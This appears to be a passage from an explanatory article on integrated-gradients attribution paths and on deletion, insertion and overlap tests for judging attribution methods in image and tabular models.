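Murphy and Shrestha also used functions of two features to show what each path responds to. They placed a small bump in the output and moved it in a circle around the baseline, far from the input they were explaining. The shares from integrated gradients changed sharply whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to the input. A bump that doesn't reach either end of the line leaves the total unchanged, so it lowers one feature's share by as much as it raises the other's.

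The serial path would move this shadow to the stretch where both features are still changing. For an input of (1, 3), a small round bump just to one side of (0.5, 0.5) would affect only the serial shares, and one just to one side of (0.5, 1.5) would affect only the diagonal shares. A small bump at (1, 2) would affect neither, because only feature 2 is changing there on the serial path, and its share would rise and then fall by the same amount. Reveal-IG weakens the effect by averaging over a wide region early on, but it takes about seven times as long to compute for images.

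For tabular data, Reveal-IG measures progress by entropy, which is how uncertain a feature's value still is. Murphy and Shrestha let every feature lose the same fraction of its entropy at each step, so all features finish together, as on the diagonal. They chose this partly to stop features with little entropy from finishing early. A serial version would remove the same amount of entropy from every unfinished feature at each step, so features with little entropy would finish early. It would give features such as age and income a common unit, and it would be easy to compare with the existing version.

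### What the tests can tell us

Sundararajan and colleagues objected to tests of this kind in 2017. If the score drops when we delete the most important pixels, it may be because the network has never seen an image with holes in it. Checking whether the credit falls on the marked object penalises a method for correctly reporting that the model uses the background, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They turned to axioms because they found no test that could separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

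The later results support them. In Salek and Enguehard's experiment, masking pixels at random scored 0.16, about three quarters of the score for integrated gradients, so damage to the picture accounts for much of the drop. On Open Images, the edge detector matched the marked objects better than integrated gradients did, although it does not use the model.

For the earlier picture of a dark bird on snow, the serial path would score badly on an overlap test with a black baseline and well with a white one. The test would mostly measure whether the object is darker than its surroundings.

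One reply is to retrain the network on the altered images, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Kim and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. When they removed the half of the pixels that the spectral path ranked highest, accuracy after retraining fell to about 30 per cent, lower than for any other method they tried. But retraining produces a different model. If two pixels carry the same information and the original network used only one, the new network can use the other when the first is removed, and the test will wrongly indicate that the first didn't matter.

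Kim and colleagues also used a test that fills the gaps in a way that hides the shape of the removed region, since the outline can reveal the object. The spectral path ranked first on all three networks. The researchers combine these results with overlap tests, and they acknowledge that the mathematics of their path does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Still, agreement between several tests makes it less likely that a quirk of one test explains the result.

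It doesn't fix a limitation that deletion and insertion tests share. If removed features go back to their baseline values, these tests evaluate the model only at points where each feature is either fully present or fully absent. The Shapley-Shubik rule uses the model's outputs at the same points, which may partly explain why KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, beat integrated gradients on both of Murphy and Shrestha's removal tests for all three of their tabular datasets.

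The serial path and the diagonal can give different shares because of how the model behaves between the baseline and the input. For the window, removing either dimension takes the output from 3 to 0, and restoring either one alone leaves it at 0. The removal and restoration curves are therefore the same whichever dimension goes first, so serial shares of 0.5 and 2.5 get the same score as diagonal shares of 1.5 and 1.5.
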